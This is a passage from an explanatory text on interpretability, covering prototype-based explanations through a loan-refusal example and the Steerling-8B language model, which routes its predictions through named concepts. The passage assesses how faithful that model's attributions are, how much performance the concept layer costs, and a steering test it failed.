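where d is the distance between z and p, and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the result finite. Similarity is highest at a distance of 0 and approaches 0 as the distance grows. The network keeps the best match for each prototype, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. During training, the software moves each prototype onto the activations of a real training example, so that there is something to show.

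The sum is exact, but the distances are between activations, while people compare the pictures. Different inputs can have identical activations, as the loan network's hidden layer shows. One applicant has a very short history (H = 1) and uses half her limit. Another has a medium history (H = 0.5) and uses all of hers. Both have missed payments and recent inquiries. Both applicants produce the hidden activations 0.5, 1 and 1, so the distance between them is 0 and their similarity is the maximum possible. Both score 1.5 and are refused.

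If the second applicant were a prototype, the bank could truthfully tell the first that it refused her because she resembles this customer. After comparing the two files, she would probably conclude that the bank thought she had used up her credit, even if the model had matched them on something else. Similarly, a model might match two medical scans on brightness or texture while the doctor sees a similar lesion. The prototype doesn't show which property produced the match, so the doctor would have to change one property at a time and see how the similarity changes.

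### A language model with a concept layer

Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs applied concept bottlenecks to a whole language model. Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters, and its final layers route predictions through more than 33,000 named concepts. Software labelled each passage of the training text with these concepts.

They call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions:

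- **Agreement:** the attribution predicts, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone makes a specified change to the model or its input.
- **Validity:** the change is of a kind that the model met in training.

Validity concerns the erratic behaviour that removal tests can cause. Steerling learned to fill in words hidden by a mask, and the share of hidden words varied during training, so a missing word is an ordinary input for this model.

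For concepts, agreement comes from the architecture. The model splits its final activations h into a part k from the named concepts, a part u from unnamed concepts that it found for itself, and a remainder ε:

h = k + u + ε.

A word's score is a weighted sum of h, so it splits exactly into the same three parts. The exact split proves little on its own, because the remainder is whatever k and u leave over, and the equation would hold even if both were random. Error nodes guarantee that an attribution graph reaches the right total in a similar way. Training therefore has to make the prediction depend on the concepts, which it does by randomly dropping the remainder and penalising whatever the unnamed concepts fail to reconstruct. To limit leakage, it also replaces many predicted concepts with the correct labels.

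By the researchers' measure, k and u account for about 88 per cent of the size of the model's word scores. That figure includes the unnamed concepts, which outnumber the named ones three to one, so a person could read a smaller share. People rated how well possible names fit a concept's characteristic words, giving the automatic names an average of 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50. These ratings support the automatic names but do not rule out leakage, because a name can fit a concept's characteristic words even if the concept encodes something else.

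A contribution to one word's score can also mislead on its own. If "missed payments" added 2 to the score for "refuse" and 3 to the score for "approve", it would make approval more likely. An explanation of A's refusal would therefore have to compare contributions to both words' scores.

The guarantee is weaker for input words. Madsen and colleagues define a word's importance as the effect of masking it, but they calculate integrated gradients from the mask to the word. The integrated gradients can differ from the masking effect, as they did for A's card use. The path from the mask to the word also passes through blends of the two that never occurred in training, where each position held either a word or the mask.

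Steerling can also retrieve training passages similar to its output, but the researchers say plainly that similarity does not establish influence.

To measure how much the concept layer reduces performance, they trained ordinary next-word models and models that fill in hidden words, each with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They conclude that the layer reduces performance by the same small amount at every scale. The comparison is least reliable for the smallest models, where the concept layer made up about 89 per cent of the parameters, compared with 4 per cent in Steerling. The fitted curves are also uncertain. For next-word models with the concept layer, the estimated lowest achievable loss is 1.19, with an interval from about 0.5 to 1.6.

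Steerling's average benchmark score was within about 10 per cent of the scores of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This is the company's own result, and differences in training make it impossible to say how much of the gap comes from the concept layer. In smaller trials, removing the remainder made the model fully readable by sending every prediction through the concepts, but it reduced performance enough that the researchers kept the remainder.

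The first version also failed one of Madsen and colleagues' own tests, in which they added a concept's direction to the model's activations and checked whether the model's text moved towards that concept. About a third of the less common concepts did not become active at any strength, and the quality of the text fell. Asking for the concept in the prompt gave better results overall. Madsen and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of validity, because the model's training had not included such changes, and they added a later training phase that did.
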